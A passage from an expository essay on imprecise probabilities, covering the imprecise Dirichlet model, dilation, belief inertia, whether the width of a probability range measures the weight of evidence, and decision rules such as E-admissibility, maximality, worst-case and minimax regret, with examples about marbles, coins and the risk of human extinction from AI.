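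Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, suggests setting s to 1 or 2 and explains why it should not be very small or very large. As s approaches 0, the range shrinks to the observed proportion, so after drawing one red marble you would be practically certain that the next will be red. As s grows without limit, the range stays close to the full interval from 0 to 1, and you never learn anything.

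One argument for s = 1 is that it gives the same limits for the next draw as a standard method that uses no starting probabilities. An argument for s = 2 is that, with two outcomes, it is the smallest value for which the set includes Beta(1, 1). But including the equivalent distribution for ten colours would require s = 10, and Bernard thinks such distributions give unreasonable results when there are many colours. He describes the choice of s as unsettled.

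Another way to choose s is to decide how quickly the range should narrow. If one draw should halve its width, s must be 1. *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test on the probability* (2014) applies the same rule to a test that compares measurements from two groups, where halving the width after one measurement from each group requires s to be about 0.41. So even people who agree on this rule will need different values of s for different problems.

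The choice of s matters most for events that have never happened. After 50 red marbles in 100 draws, changing s from 1 to 2 only widens the range from about 49.5%–50.5% to 49%–51%. After no red marbles in 100 draws, the same change nearly doubles the upper probability, from about 1% to 2%. The lower probability stays at 0 until a red marble is drawn, which seems right because the bag may not contain any.

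The evidence can also be much less informative about the contents of the bag than about the next draw. Bernard considers a case with no occurrences in 100 trials and asks whether the true chance is above or below 1 in 1,000. With s = 1, the probability that it is above 1 in 1,000 ranges from 0 to about 90%. The range is so wide because 100 trials without an occurrence are likely even if the chance is slightly more than 1 in 1,000.

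Engineers face this problem when they estimate how often backup systems fail together. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, consider a system with four identical components. Of 36 recorded failures, 35 involved a single component, one involved two, and none involved three or four. Before seeing these records, the analyst thought that at most 1.5% of failures would involve exactly three components.

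With s = 2, the records reduce this upper probability to less than 0.1%. Troffaes and colleagues think that 36 failures are too few to justify such a large drop. They recommend a range of values for s, here 1 to 10, which leaves the upper probability at about 0.3%. They chose 10 by asking how many single failures it would take to persuade the analyst to halve the upper probability of several components failing together. An analyst can answer that question more easily than a question about s itself.

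Using several values of s also shows when the evidence conflicts with what you expected. Suppose you expect 10% to 20% of marbles to be red, but 8 of the first 10 you draw are red. With s fixed at 10, your new range is 45% to 50%, which is narrower than before even though the draws were surprising. If s can be anything from 1 to 10, the range is 45% to about 75%, which better reflects your doubts about your original estimate.

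This model cannot easily be extended to extinction by AI because it assumes that the order of the observations doesn't matter. We could count the years in which AI has not caused extinction, but the years before anyone had built powerful AI are weak evidence about the years after.

### Ranges without a correct probability

Many statisticians use sets of probability functions for sensitivity analysis. They assume that one function in the set is correct but don't know which, so they repeat a calculation with several of them to see how much the result changes. Troffaes and colleagues describe their own method this way. Under this interpretation, a range of 3% to 8% means that the correct probability is somewhere in that range, as it does for someone who believes in a hidden number.

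Walley's theory can use the same calculations without assuming that there is a correct probability. The range describes which bets a person is willing to accept, and they may have no other commitments. Walley also thought that most ranges describe a person's commitments only in part. Someone who reports 3% to 8% may find after more thought that they would pay 4p for the extinction ticket. Their range left out that commitment, but they need not have had an exact probability all along.

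The two readings can lead to different sets, as with rain in Lima and a horse race in Tokyo. If one function is correct and the events are unrelated, the set should contain only functions that treat them as independent, which excludes the averages that caused trouble for Levi. On Walley's reading, the averages can remain in the set if being unrelated requires only that the range for rain stay the same, as in Levi's reply to Luce.

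The readings also differ on whether it makes sense to give probabilities to the functions themselves. If one function is correct, you could average the functions, weighting each by how likely it is to be the correct one. If no function is correct, the weights can't be probabilities of being correct. They might still measure how much you trust each function, but you would have to explain why you should average them.

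### Maximal options

Walley's rule for choosing between options also follows from the prices people would pay. An option is maximal if no single alternative beats it under every probability function in the credal set. Put in terms of previsions, option a is maximal if there is no available option b for which

lower(b − a) > 0.

The gamble b − a is what you get by giving up a in exchange for b. If its lower prevision is positive, you would pay something to make the exchange, so you should not choose a.

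An option can fail to be maximal even if its range of expected values overlaps with that of every other option. Suppose option a pays £10 if an untested coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and option b pays £1 more than a either way. The expected value of a ranges from £0 to £10 and that of b from £1 to £11. These ranges overlap, but b is better by £1 under every probability function, so a is not maximal.

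In the earlier example, two bets each win $55 or lose $45 on opposite sides of a coin. Exchanging "decline both" for the bet on heads has a lower prevision of −$45, because one of the probability functions makes tails certain. The same is true of the bet on tails, with the sides reversed. Declining is therefore maximal, even though it isn't the best option under any single function. Every E-admissible option is also maximal, because under at least one function no other option beats it. Walley's rule therefore permits every option that Levi's does.

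### The objection to exact endpoints

If "5%" is too exact for the evidence, "3% to 8%" may seem worse, because it contains two exact numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this as the start of a regress. If uncertainty about the right number justifies using a set of probability functions, uncertainty about the right set might justify using a set of sets, and so on. Jon Williamson (not the Timothy Williamson mentioned earlier) argues that we should avoid the regress by keeping to a single probability.

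The Encyclopedia answers that people's actual beliefs are probably more complicated than any of these models, and that we should use the simplest model that does what we need. A set of probabilities can represent suspended judgment and options that a person cannot rank, which a single probability cannot do. A set of sets is more complex still, so we should use one only if it solves a further problem.

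Walley's interpretation suggests a better reply. If you are unsure whether you would pay 2.5p or 3.5p for the extinction ticket, you can give 2.5% as your lower probability. This may leave out a commitment you would accept, but it doesn't add one you wouldn't. Similarly, you can raise your upper probability if you aren't sure that you would sell at 8p. Changing a point estimate from 5% to 6%, however, gives up your willingness to sell at 5p and also commits you to buying at 6p. You can therefore round a range cautiously by widening it, but rounding a single number in either direction adds a commitment.

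This shows that an endpoint is less demanding than a point estimate, but it doesn't show that any particular endpoint is right. In the imprecise Dirichlet model, 5 red marbles in 10 draws give a range of 41.7% to 58.3% if the parameter s is 2 and 45.5% to 54.5% if s is 1, and the draws don't determine which value of s to use.

Exact endpoints can also affect decisions. In the earlier insurance example, cover was worth buying if the probability of a catastrophe was above about 4.6%. With a range of 4.5% to 8%, going without insurance is maximal, but with a range of 4.7% to 8% it is not. Rounding outwards avoids unwarranted commitments, but may make the range so wide that it hardly restricts choices.

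### Whether betting prices measure belief

Jon Williamson also objects to defining beliefs by separate buying and selling prices. If you refused every bet unless the odds were extremely favourable, we would learn very little about your credences from your refusals. He thinks we would learn more if you had to name one price at which you would either buy or sell.

This is partly right, because you might refuse to trade the extinction ticket at any price between 1p and 50p simply because you dislike gambling, even if your evidence supports a much narrower range. You might also suspect that anyone who offers you a bet knows something you don't. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein use this suspicion to explain why people avoid betting on urns with unknown contents. A gap between someone's buying and selling prices may therefore come from dislike of gambling or distrust of the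 other side rather than a lack of evidence.

Walley's definition tries to exclude some of these influences by assuming that you value each extra pound equally and have no special attitude to risk. De Finetti's definition needs similar assumptions, and other influences can affect a single price too, as the rates at Lloyd's showed. The philosopher Mark Kaplan adds, much as Keynes did, that naming a number because you have to doesn't show that you have a reason for it.

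The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat observed prices as a direct measure of belief, but it applies to single prices as well as to ranges. It also leaves open other ways of explaining ranges. The Encyclopedia suggests that a credence is whatever plays the right part in a person's assertions and reasoning as well as their bets.

Asking about fair odds, as Howson and Urbach proposed, would avoid some of these difficulties and also work for extinction. A person with a range of 3% to 8% could say that a price below 3p clearly favours the buyer of the extinction ticket and a price above 8p clearly favours the seller. For prices in between, they would not judge which side has the better deal.

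## Whether the width of a range measures the weight of evidence

Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model gives a much narrower range for the next marble after 50 reds in 100 draws than after 5 in 10. Results like this make it attractive to propose that the more evidence a probability rests on, the narrower its range. The range's position between 0 and 1 would then show the balance of the evidence and its width would show the weight, two things that Keynes distinguished.

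The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Walley tentatively suggested this himself. Henry Kyburg had already proposed it in 1961. Peden restates Kyburg's measure so that higher numbers mean more weight:

weight(X) = 1 − (upper(X) − lower(X)).

The formula gives an exact probability a weight of 1 and a range of 0 to 1 a weight of 0. It also gives a claim and its denial the same weight, as Keynes thought it should be. If the range for a claim is 3% to 8%, the range for its denial is 92% to 97%, which is just as wide.

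The philosopher Franz Huber interprets the width of the range as the degree to which the evidence supports neither the claim nor its denial. If lower probabilities measure support, the evidence in this example supports the claim to a degree of 3% and its denial to a degree of 92%, which leaves a width of 5%. Single probabilities for a claim and its denial always add up to 100%, so on this view anyone who insists on single numbers must hold that all evidence divides its support fully between the two.

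The proposal also handles some simple cases well. James Joyce would give exactly 50% to heads on a coin known to be fair, and a range of 0% to 100% to heads on an untested coin. But the proposal fails if people can gain evidence while their range stays the same or gets wider.

### Conflicting and discredited evidence

Suppose you want to know how likely a bent coin is to land heads. A witness who has studied the coin says it favours heads, and you adopt a range of 60% to 80%. Then an equally reliable witness says it favours tails. That report alone would have led you to a range of 20% to 40%. If you can't fault either witness, you may adopt a range of 20% to 80%. Your range is now three times as wide, even though you have heard twice as much testimony.

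You could instead update every function in your credal set on both reports. If every function treats the witnesses as independent and equally reliable, the reports cancel out and your range returns to what it was before you heard either. Its width then doesn't show that you have heard any testimony.

Measurements can conflict in the same way. Peden discusses Teddy Seidenfeld's example of testing the hypothesis that the volume of a hollow cube lies within certain limits. You can fill the cube with liquid and measure the liquid, or cut a rod to the length of an edge and measure the rod. Suppose the liquid measurement alone would give the hypothesis a probability of 1% to 3%, and the rod measurement alone would give it 97% to 99%. If you have no data on how often the hypothesis is true when the methods disagree like this, Kyburg's rules give the smallest range that covers both results, 1% to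 99%, which is almost as wide as the range you would have without any measurements.

A range can also widen because you learn that earlier evidence was bad. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, imagines an urn of 100 balls, 30 of them black and the rest red or blue in an unknown mix. Your range for drawing a blue ball is 0 to 70%. A friend you usually trust tells you that between 30 and 60 of the balls are blue, so you narrow the range to 30% to 60%. Then an even more trustworthy friend convinces you that the first was lying, and you go back to roughly 0 to 70%. You know more than you did at the start, but your range is about as wide.

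Lyon uses the same formula as Kyburg but says it measures specificity, which he distinguishes from Keynes's weight. This distinction fits all these cases. The two witnesses gave you more evidence about the coin, but the evidence as a whole does less to settle how likely heads is.

### Dilation

Conflict and deception are obvious reasons to become less sure. Dilation is stranger, because a range gets wider whichever of the possible things you learn. The philosopher Roger White devised the best-known example.

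Suppose your range for a claim X is 20% to 70%. Someone who knows whether X is true takes a fair coin and paints over both sides. They write "X" on the heads side and "not X" on the tails side if X is true, and the other way round if X is false. They toss the coin in front of you and it lands with "X" showing. You now know that the coin landed heads if and only if X is true.

Before the toss, every function in your credal set gives heads a probability of exactly 50%. Take a function that gives X a probability of x and treats X as independent of whether the coin lands heads. The "X" side can land up with heads and X true, which has a probability of x/2, or with tails and X false, which has a probability of (1 − x)/2. These add up to 1/2, so after you see "X", the probability of heads is

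(x/2) / (1/2) = x.

If you see "not X" instead, the probability of heads is 1 − x.

| Probability of X | Heads, before the toss | Heads, after seeing "X" | Heads, after seeing "not X" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 50% | 70% | 30% |

Your range for heads therefore goes from exactly 50% to either 20%–70% or 30%–80%. By Kyburg's formula, the weight falls from 1 to 0.5 whichever side lands up, even though you have learned something and have no reason to doubt anything you knew before.

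White thinks this shows that something is wrong with imprecise probabilities. In his version you know nothing about X, so its range is 0 to 1, and the range for heads becomes 0 to 1 whichever side you see. He appeals to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which says that your present credence should match the credence you expect to have after learning more. For example, if you know that you will be 70% confident of something after hearing tomorrow's news, whatever the news is, you should be 70% confident now.

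The Reflection Principle seems to require a range of 0 to 1 for heads before the coin is tossed, even though you know the coin is fair. Eva and Stern explain in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that the example sets this principle against the rule that credences should match known chances, and that most philosophers accept both.

Joyce replies that the writing on the coin is relevant to whether it landed heads, and seems irrelevant only because you don't know which outcome it supports. Anna Mahtani's handbook chapter *Imprecise Probabilities* gives an example in which X is the claim that you have just won the lottery. You are almost certain that X is false, so if you see "X" you should be almost certain that the coin landed tails. When your range for X is instead 0 to 1, some functions in your set treat "X" as strong evidence for heads and others as strong evidence for tails, so you have relevant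 evidence but no settled view about how to read it.

Another reply is that White should have compared whole states of belief, each of which is a set of functions, rather than the ranges for heads. Joyce also makes this point, as do Bradley and Steele (2013) in *Uncertainty, Learning and the ‘Problem’ of Dilation*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. After you see "X", every function in your set assigns probability 1 to "X" having landed up, and after you see "not X", every function assigns it probability 0. The two states of belief therefore differ even if their ranges for heads are the same, so there is no single future state for you to adopt in advance.

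Each function on its own also obeys the Reflection Principle. If a function gives X a probability of x, its probability for heads has an equal chance of moving to x or to 1 − x, which average 50%. Your beliefs were also partly imprecise before the toss, because the probability that the coin would land heads with "X" showing was x/2, which ranged from 10% to 35%.

Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that Joyce's account can lead to inconsistent beliefs when combined with the Reflection Principle. If so, defenders of imprecise credences must either find a compelling reason to reject the principle or accept that the rational credences in White's example are exact.

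Arthur Paul Pedersen and Gregory Wheeler looked for the conditions under which dilation happens. Their *Demystifying Dilation* (2014) points out that you can avoid it if you know that a claim is independent of everything you might learn. In White's example, whether the coin landed heads is independent of X, but it is independent of which side you see only under a function that gives X exactly 50%. Nielsen and Stewart's *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation* shows that some of Pedersen and Wheeler's more general results are false. The point about independence still holds, because the range cannot change if every function gives heads the same probability before and after you look.

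The problem would remain even if we gave up numbers altogether. Eva and Stern describe two coins. One is fair, and the other has a black side and a grey side, but you know nothing else about it. You judge heads and tails equally likely on the fair coin, but you can't compare black with grey. Then you learn that the fair coin landed heads if and only if the other one landed black. You must now judge heads exactly as likely as black, and tails exactly as likely as grey.

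So if you still can't compare black with grey, you can no longer compare heads with tails. You would also lose this comparison if you learned instead that the fair coin landed heads if and only if the other coin landed grey. Keynes's incomparable probabilities are therefore subject to something very like dilation, and rejecting credal sets is not enough to avoid it.

The replies make a good case that dilation can be rational, but they don't show that width measures weight. If Joyce is right, your range has widened even though you have gained relevant evidence about the toss. The Encyclopedia adds that your original 50% was exact because the set-up was symmetrical, not because you had gathered a lot of evidence. It concludes that a narrow range does not always indicate weight.

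### When free information seems harmful

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for a person with a single probability function. The person can always ignore the information, and it may lead to a better choice. After his paper appeared, Levi and Seidenfeld sent him an example of dilation, which seems to break this rule.

In White's example, suppose you can bet on whether the painted coin has landed heads, winning £11 if it has and losing £10 if it hasn't. Before you look at the writing, the bet has an expected value of 50p, so you accept it. If you look first, your range for heads becomes 20%–70% or 30%–80%, and the bet's lowest expected value becomes −£5.80 or −£3.70. If you use the worst-case test, you will then decline the bet whichever side you see. Looking would lose you a bet worth 50p, so you should be willing to pay up to 50p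 to avoid being shown the coin.

No single function in the set gives you a reason to do this. Under the function that gives X a probability of 70%, you should look, accept the bet if you see "X" and decline it if you see "not X". You have a 1/2 chance of seeing "X", and the bet is then worth £4.70, so looking raises your expected winnings from 50p to £2.35. Under the function that gives X exactly 50%, looking makes no difference.

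Good's theorem still holds for each function, provided you then choose by that function. It fails here because the final choice depends on the worst case across the set. Levi's rule of E-admissibility would by itself also permit you to accept the bet after looking, so the loss is not inevitable. The Encyclopedia reports that Bradley and Steele later argued that part of Good's result still holds for credal sets.

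### Belief inertia

In Levi's example of the faulty machine, a range of 0 to 1 stayed the same no matter how many tests the inquirer ran. Philosophers call this belief inertia. In Susanna Rinard's example, you are testing the claim that all the marbles in an urn are green, and every marble you draw is green. You have gained evidence, but Kyburg's formula still gives that evidence a weight of 0.

The same thing can happen with the next toss of a coin. In Mahtani's example, an untested coin lands heads 24 times in a row. If your credal set includes every function that fits the possible chances, some of those functions change so little in response to the evidence that they still give heads a tiny probability on the 25th toss. The imprecise Dirichlet model avoids this because its fixed value of s excludes such functions.

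Inertia disappears as soon as a range excludes the extremes. Suppose your range for a claim is 1% to 99%, and you get evidence that is ten times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. At the lower end, the odds rise from 1:99 to 10:99, which is a probability of about 9.2%. At the upper end they rise from 99:1 to 990:1, or about 99.9%. The range has become 9.2% to 99.9%. Here is how the width changes with further independent evidence of the same strength:

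| Starting range | Width at the start | After one piece of evidence | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 to 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.909 | 0.500 |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.980 | 0.907 | 0.497 | 0.090 |

The ranges in the two lower rows start with almost the same width, but after three pieces of evidence one is more than five times as wide as the other. The width therefore depends heavily on the starting range as well as on the amount of evidence. Two people with the same evidence could give ranges of very different widths because one had originally ruled out probabilities below 1% and the other only those below 0.1%.

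Walley was not troubled by inertia. He thought that a range of 0 to 1 is a trivial model of complete ignorance that nobody should expect to be useful in practice, but that a range nearly as wide can still lead to reasonable conclusions. Rinard goes further and argues that 0 to 1 is never a legitimate state of belief. But she also points out that any narrower starting range seems arbitrary, which was also the problem with Levi's 5% and 55%.

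Joyce's view makes the problem hard to avoid. He thinks credences should be no more definite than the evidence requires, so if you know only that a chance lies between two limits, your range should cover everything between them. He allows an exception if you know more. For example, if you know the coin came from a bag in which every biased coin had a partner with the opposite bias, you may give heads exactly 50%. But this exception doesn't help someone who knows nothing about the coin, and Mahtani notes that a similar problem of inertia remains.

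Lyon suggests that a person with no evidence about a claim should have no credence in it, not even a range of 0 to 1. Credal sets are only models of belief, and on his view they are unsuitable when there is no evidence to represent. This removes the trap but does not settle which credal set a person should adopt after getting their first evidence.

Another approach is to discard functions that predicted the evidence badly. The Encyclopedia traces the idea to Nic Wilson and Marco Cattaneo and says it needs more work. Suppose your range for a claim is 0 to 1, and you observe something with a probability of 50% if the claim is true and 5% if it is false. A function that assigned the claim a probability of 1 assigned your observation 50%, while one that assigned the claim 0 assigned your observation only 5%.

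You might drop every function that gave the observation less than a fifth of the highest probability that any function gave it, which here means less than 10%. This removes the functions that gave the claim less than 1/9. Updating the rest gives a range of about 56% to 100%, so you have learned something.

But the choice of a fifth is arbitrary. If you dropped only functions that gave the observation less than a tenth of the highest probability, you would drop none, and the range would stay at 0 to 1. The method also doesn't prevent dilation. Every function gives each side of White's coin the same probability of landing up, so you have no reason to discard any.

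In *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, Moss (2020) tries to solve both inertia and the conflict with the Reflection Principle by constraining the credal set as a whole.

### Peden's defence of width

Peden accepts that these problems arise in other theories but argues that Kyburg's avoids most of them. He illustrates the measure with Peirce's bag of beans, asking how probable it is that the mix in a sample matches the mix in the bag to within 1%. He assumes that this probability is between 2% and 100% for a sample of two beans, which gives a weight of 0.02, and between about 73% and 100% for a sample of 3,000, which gives a weight of 0.73. The measure also resolves Popper's paradox, because 1,500 heads in 3,000 tosses can narrow the range for heads on the next toss from 0%–100% to 47%–53%.

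The rule that Levi criticised prevents dilation in standard cases. Under that rule, a narrower range from a general class takes precedence over a wider range from a more specific one if the two don't conflict. Suppose you draw a card from a pile of 40 in which half the cards are red, and you don't know how many have even numbers. You then learn that your card is red if and only if its number is even. You now know that the card belongs to a more specific class, but you don't know how many cards in that class are red. You therefore keep the 50% probability of red that you got from the whole pile.

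Peden has a good argument for this rule. Every card belongs to a class that contains only that card, and before you look at it, you don't know whether the proportion of red cards in that class is 0 or 1. If you always used the most specific class, the range for red would be 0 to 1 until you saw the card, and statistics about the pile would be useless.

But the rule also creates a problem for "even". Since your card is even if and only if it is red, Kyburg must also give "even" exactly 50%. Its range shrinks from 0–1 to a single number, and its weight jumps from 0 to 1. The same would happen if you learned that the card is red if and only if it is odd. You could therefore know in advance that you would end up at 50%, which conflicts with the Reflection Principle, as White's coin did. It is also hard to believe that one remark linking two features of a card takes you from no evidence about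 one of them to the maximum possible amount.

Kyburg's theory avoids belief inertia in the same way, because any known frequency that gives a narrower range can replace 0 to 1. But the hollow cube shows that the theory still has the problem of conflicting evidence. Peden replies that the weight does fall when the measurements disagree. He distinguishes the number of relevant facts you have from how much you can learn about the hypothesis from your evidence as a whole, and says that Keynes meant the second by "weight". This second quantity is useful, but as with Peden's urn of tickets, "specificity" seems a better name for it.

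Width also stops changing with new evidence once a probability is exact. Suppose you heat a metal rod many times and establish that it doesn't expand. This refutes the claim that all metal rods expand when heated, so the claim's probability is exactly 0 and its weight is 1. Finding another rod that doesn't expand cannot raise the weight. Peden answers that the discovery makes your evidence more reliable without giving you more evidence about the claim. If so, you need to consider reliability as well as width to judge how well grounded a probability is.

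### Recording reliability separately

Some theories keep the credal set and record reliability as a separate quantity. Daniel Ellsberg proposed one in 1961. As Mahtani explains, a person starts with a set of reasonable probability functions, settles on a best estimate and also has a degree of confidence in that estimate, from 0 to 1. The value of an option is

confidence × expected value on the best estimate + (1 − confidence) × lowest expected value.

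Suppose two people have a range of 20% to 80% for heads and a best estimate of 50%. A ticket that pays £100 for heads is worth £50 on the best estimate and £20 in the worst case. If one person has a confidence of 0.9 in the best estimate and the other has a confidence of 0.2, the first values the ticket at £47 and the second at £26. They have the same range, so its width can't explain the difference.

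Gärdenfors and Sahlin, who devised the tennis example, gave each probability function its own degree of reliability. A person sets aside the functions that are too unreliable and applies the worst-case test to the rest. In Brian Hill's related theory, a person has several nested credal sets. You might be fairly confident that the probability of heads is between 40% and 60%, and much more confident that it is between 20% and 80%. When more is at stake, you rely on the wider range. Gathering evidence may make you as confident in the narrower range as you were in the wider one.

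These theories can distinguish a juror who has heard nothing from one who has heard ten good witnesses on each side, even if both give the same range. But they need a way to assign the reliabilities, and Keynes had no method for measuring his w either. The reliabilities can't be probabilities that each function is correct, because the functions could then be averaged into a single number. Hill avoids this by only ranking levels of confidence, but a ranking doesn't show whether your "fairly confident" means the same as mine.

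People's ranges seem to contain useful information. Lyon asked 350 people, recruited online, for both single credences and ranges. When he averaged the single credences and gave more influence to people with narrower ranges, the error was about 4% lower than with a simple average. He says the experiment needs repeating. The result suggests that people with narrower ranges tend to give more accurate estimates, but it doesn't show that they have more evidence.

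Kyburg himself said in 1968 that width measures weight only when the evidence is "of the same sort". Even then, people can compare widths only if they start from the same credal set. Draws from a bag of marbles meet both conditions, so a narrower range there means more evidence. In other cases, someone who gives a wide range should say whether they have little evidence, have conflicting evidence, or started with a very wide range.

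## Choosing between options when the probability is a range

People who give a range still have to act, and the range may not tell them what to do. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices that many reasonable people make deliberately, even though no single set of probabilities can explain them. His best-known example uses the urn from Levi's argument against arbitrary numbers, which holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. You draw one ball, and each bet below pays $100 or nothing:

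| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet on black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Bet on red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Bet on black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Suppose they have exact probabilities r, b and y for the three colours. Their first preference requires r to be greater than b. Their second requires b + y to be greater than r + y, so b must be greater than r, which contradicts the first. A dislike of risk can't explain the choices either, because every bet has the same two possible payoffs, and so anyone with exact probabilities should pick the bet more likely to win.

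The choices break one of Leonard Savage's axioms. If two bets pay the same when the ball is yellow, the size of that payment should not affect which bet you prefer. The bets on red and on black both pay nothing for yellow, and the other two both pay $100, but the two pairs are otherwise the same. When Ellsberg tried his examples on Savage in 1958, Savage also made choices that broke his own axioms.

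A defender of the common choices can reply that the payment for yellow matters because it changes how much you know about your chance of winning. You don't know the chance of black, but you know that the chance of "black or yellow" is 2/3. If your range for black is 0 to 2/3, the worst-case test favors the common choices. In the first pair, the lowest expected value is about $33 for red and $0 for black. In the second, it is about $67 for "black or yellow" and $33 for "red or yellow".

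The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Katie Steele with observing that these choices can't be justified by saying you have an exact credence in black but don't know what it is. Your choices should still fit some single probability, and these choices don't. Not everyone makes them, however, and some experiments suggest they are less common than researchers used to think.

### A policy choice

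Ellsberg's urn has known limits and only two options at a time. Policy choices are usually messier. Suppose a government thinks that the probability of human extinction this century, p, lies between 0.001 and 0.12. (These figures are invented.) Extinction would cost 1,000 units, and the government has four options:

- do nothing
- option A, which halves the probability and costs 10 units
- option B, which cuts it by 90% and costs 60 units
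- option C, which cuts it by 20% and costs 5 units.

Under option A, the probability of extinction falls to p/2. The expected loss from extinction is then 500p, and the policy itself costs another 10. The table gives the expected value of each option at the two ends of the range:

| | Expected value | If p = 0.001 | If p = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −1,000p | −1 | −120 |
| A | −500p − 10 | −10.5 | −70 |
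| B | −100p − 60 | −60.1 | −72 |
| C | −800p − 5 | −5.8 | −101 |

Doing nothing is better than A if p is below 0.02 and worse if p is above 0.02. C is never the best option, because doing nothing is better than C when p is below 0.025 and A is better than C when p is above about 0.017. B would be better than A only if p were above 0.125, which is outside the range. Doing nothing and A are therefore the only E-admissible options.

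C is still maximal, since no single alternative beats it across the whole range. It is better than doing nothing at the high end and better than both A and B at the low end. B is not maximal, because A always beats it.

Walley's rule therefore allows the government to choose C, but Levi's does not. There is a good argument for Levi's verdict if the government is willing to toss a coin. Suppose it adopts A on heads and does nothing on tails. On average this costs 5 units, the same as C, but cuts the probability of extinction by 25% instead of 20%. The coin toss is better than C whatever the value of p, so there seems to be little reason to choose C.

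A single estimate of p would be enough to choose an option, but the government doesn't need one. Any estimate between 2% and 12.5% leads to A, so it only needs to find out whether p is above 2%. Most of its range is above 2%, but that isn't a reason to choose A. A credal set doesn't assign probabilities to its own members, so the government can't treat the wider part of the range as more likely.

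### Comparing ranges, worst cases and regrets

Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* discusses several rules for choosing with a credal set. The most permissive is interval dominance, which excludes an option only if its highest expected value is below the lowest expected value of some alternative. In the policy case this excludes no option, not even B, because B's highest value (−60.1) is above A's lowest (−70). But B reaches −60.1 only if p is 0.001, and A falls to −70 only if p is 0.12. The rule compares the options under different probabilities of extinction, although that probability doesn't depend on which option the government is evaluating. This is a serious defect when A is better than B at every probability in the range.

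The worst-case rule ranks options by their lowest expected values. Unlike the two-step procedure that Levi allowed, it applies to all the options from the start. A ranks first at −70, followed by B at −72, C at −101 and doing nothing at −120.

However, the recommendation depends on how the government measures outcomes. Charities and public bodies often measure what a policy achieves relative to doing nothing. By this measure, doing nothing is always worth 0, A is worth 500p − 10, B is worth 900p − 60 and C is worth 200p − 5. Their lowest values are 0, −9.5, −59.1 and −4.8, so the worst-case rule now recommends doing nothing.

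Both calculations use the same facts. With a single probability, subtracting the value of doing nothing changes every option by the same amount, so their order stays the same. With a range, the amount depends on p. Doing nothing has a negative value, so subtracting it adds 1 unit to every option if p is 0.001 and 120 units if p is 0.12. The value of A rises from −10.5 to −9.5 at the low end of the range and from −70 to 50 at the high end, so its worst case is now at the low end. The first calculation seems better, because the government should care about whether humanity survives, not just how its policy compares with inaction. The second makes doing nothing look safe even though it carries the greatest risk of extinction.

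Another rule, minimax regret, avoids this problem. An option's regret at a given probability is how far its expected value falls short of the best option's. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. A's largest regret is 9.5, at p = 0.001, where doing nothing is best. The largest regrets for C, doing nothing and B are 31, 50 and 59.1, so the choice is A. Measuring values relative to doing nothing doesn't change this result, because regret depends only on the gaps between options.

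Minimax regret has a different fault, since adding an option can change which of the others it recommends. Suppose the range were 0.001 to 0.045 and the only options were doing nothing and C. The largest regrets would be 4 for doing nothing and 4.8 for C, so the rule would recommend doing nothing. If A is added, the largest regrets become 12.5 for doing nothing, 8.5 for C and 9.5 for A, so the rule recommends C. It is strange that adding A should make C a better choice than doing nothing, especially since C is not the best of the three at any probability.

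The worst-case rule is also sensitive to the ends of the range. If the upper limit were 0.13 instead of 0.12, the lowest value would be −75 for A and −73 for B, so a government following the rule would choose B and spend 60 units instead of 10. Under minimax regret, it would still choose A. Anyone who uses the worst-case rule therefore needs a good reason for the upper limit, which is often the least certain part of the estimate.

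### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that no rule of this kind can be satisfactory, and that perfectly rational people must therefore have a single credence in every claim. He admits that the opposite view is natural. In his example, a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and it seems odd to have any exact credence that the next object will be toothpaste.

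Elga's objection involves two bets, which can be illustrated with a coin of unknown bias. The tails bet wins $15 if the coin lands tails and loses $10 if it lands heads. The heads bet wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Someone offers you the tails bet and, as soon as you have accepted or declined, offers you the heads bet on the same toss. You know all this in advance, you care only about money, and your opinion of the coin won't change between the two offers.

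If you accept both bets, you are certain to gain $5, so Elga thinks it is irrational to refuse both. You don't have to accept both, though, because you might be so confident of heads that you want only the heads bet.

Anyone with a single credence will accept at least one of the two bets. If your credence in heads is x, the tails bet has an expected value of 15 − 25x dollars, which is positive when x is below 60%. The heads bet has an expected value of 25x − 10 dollars, which is positive when x is above 40%. Every x meets at least one of these conditions. But if your range is 0 to 1, the expected value of each bet ranges from −$10 to $15. Accepting and refusing are then both E-admissible for each bet, so it seems you may refuse both.

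Levi responded to the similar bets on Monday and Tuesday by saying that people who expect both offers should treat them as one decision. If you could choose among all four combinations at once, every rule discussed here would exclude refusing both. But in Elga's example you make two separate choices, and E-admissibility permits a refusal each time. Elga notes that Levi accepted this consequence because Levi didn't think people had to use the same probability function for both choices.

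The argument also applies to the extinction ticket. Someone with a range of 3% to 8% may refuse to buy it at 4p and refuse to sell it at 7p. If they know that both offers are coming, they turn down a certain profit of 3p.

Governments could make the same error with more at stake. Suppose the government in the policy case can cut the probability of extinction by a tenth for 5 units. It refuses, which is the best choice if p is below 5%. A year later it pays 8 units for another programme with the same effect, which is the best choice if p is above 8%. Both decisions are E-admissible. But if the government knew that both programmes would be available and would work equally well, it paid 3 units more than it needed to.

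### Attempts to rule out refusing both

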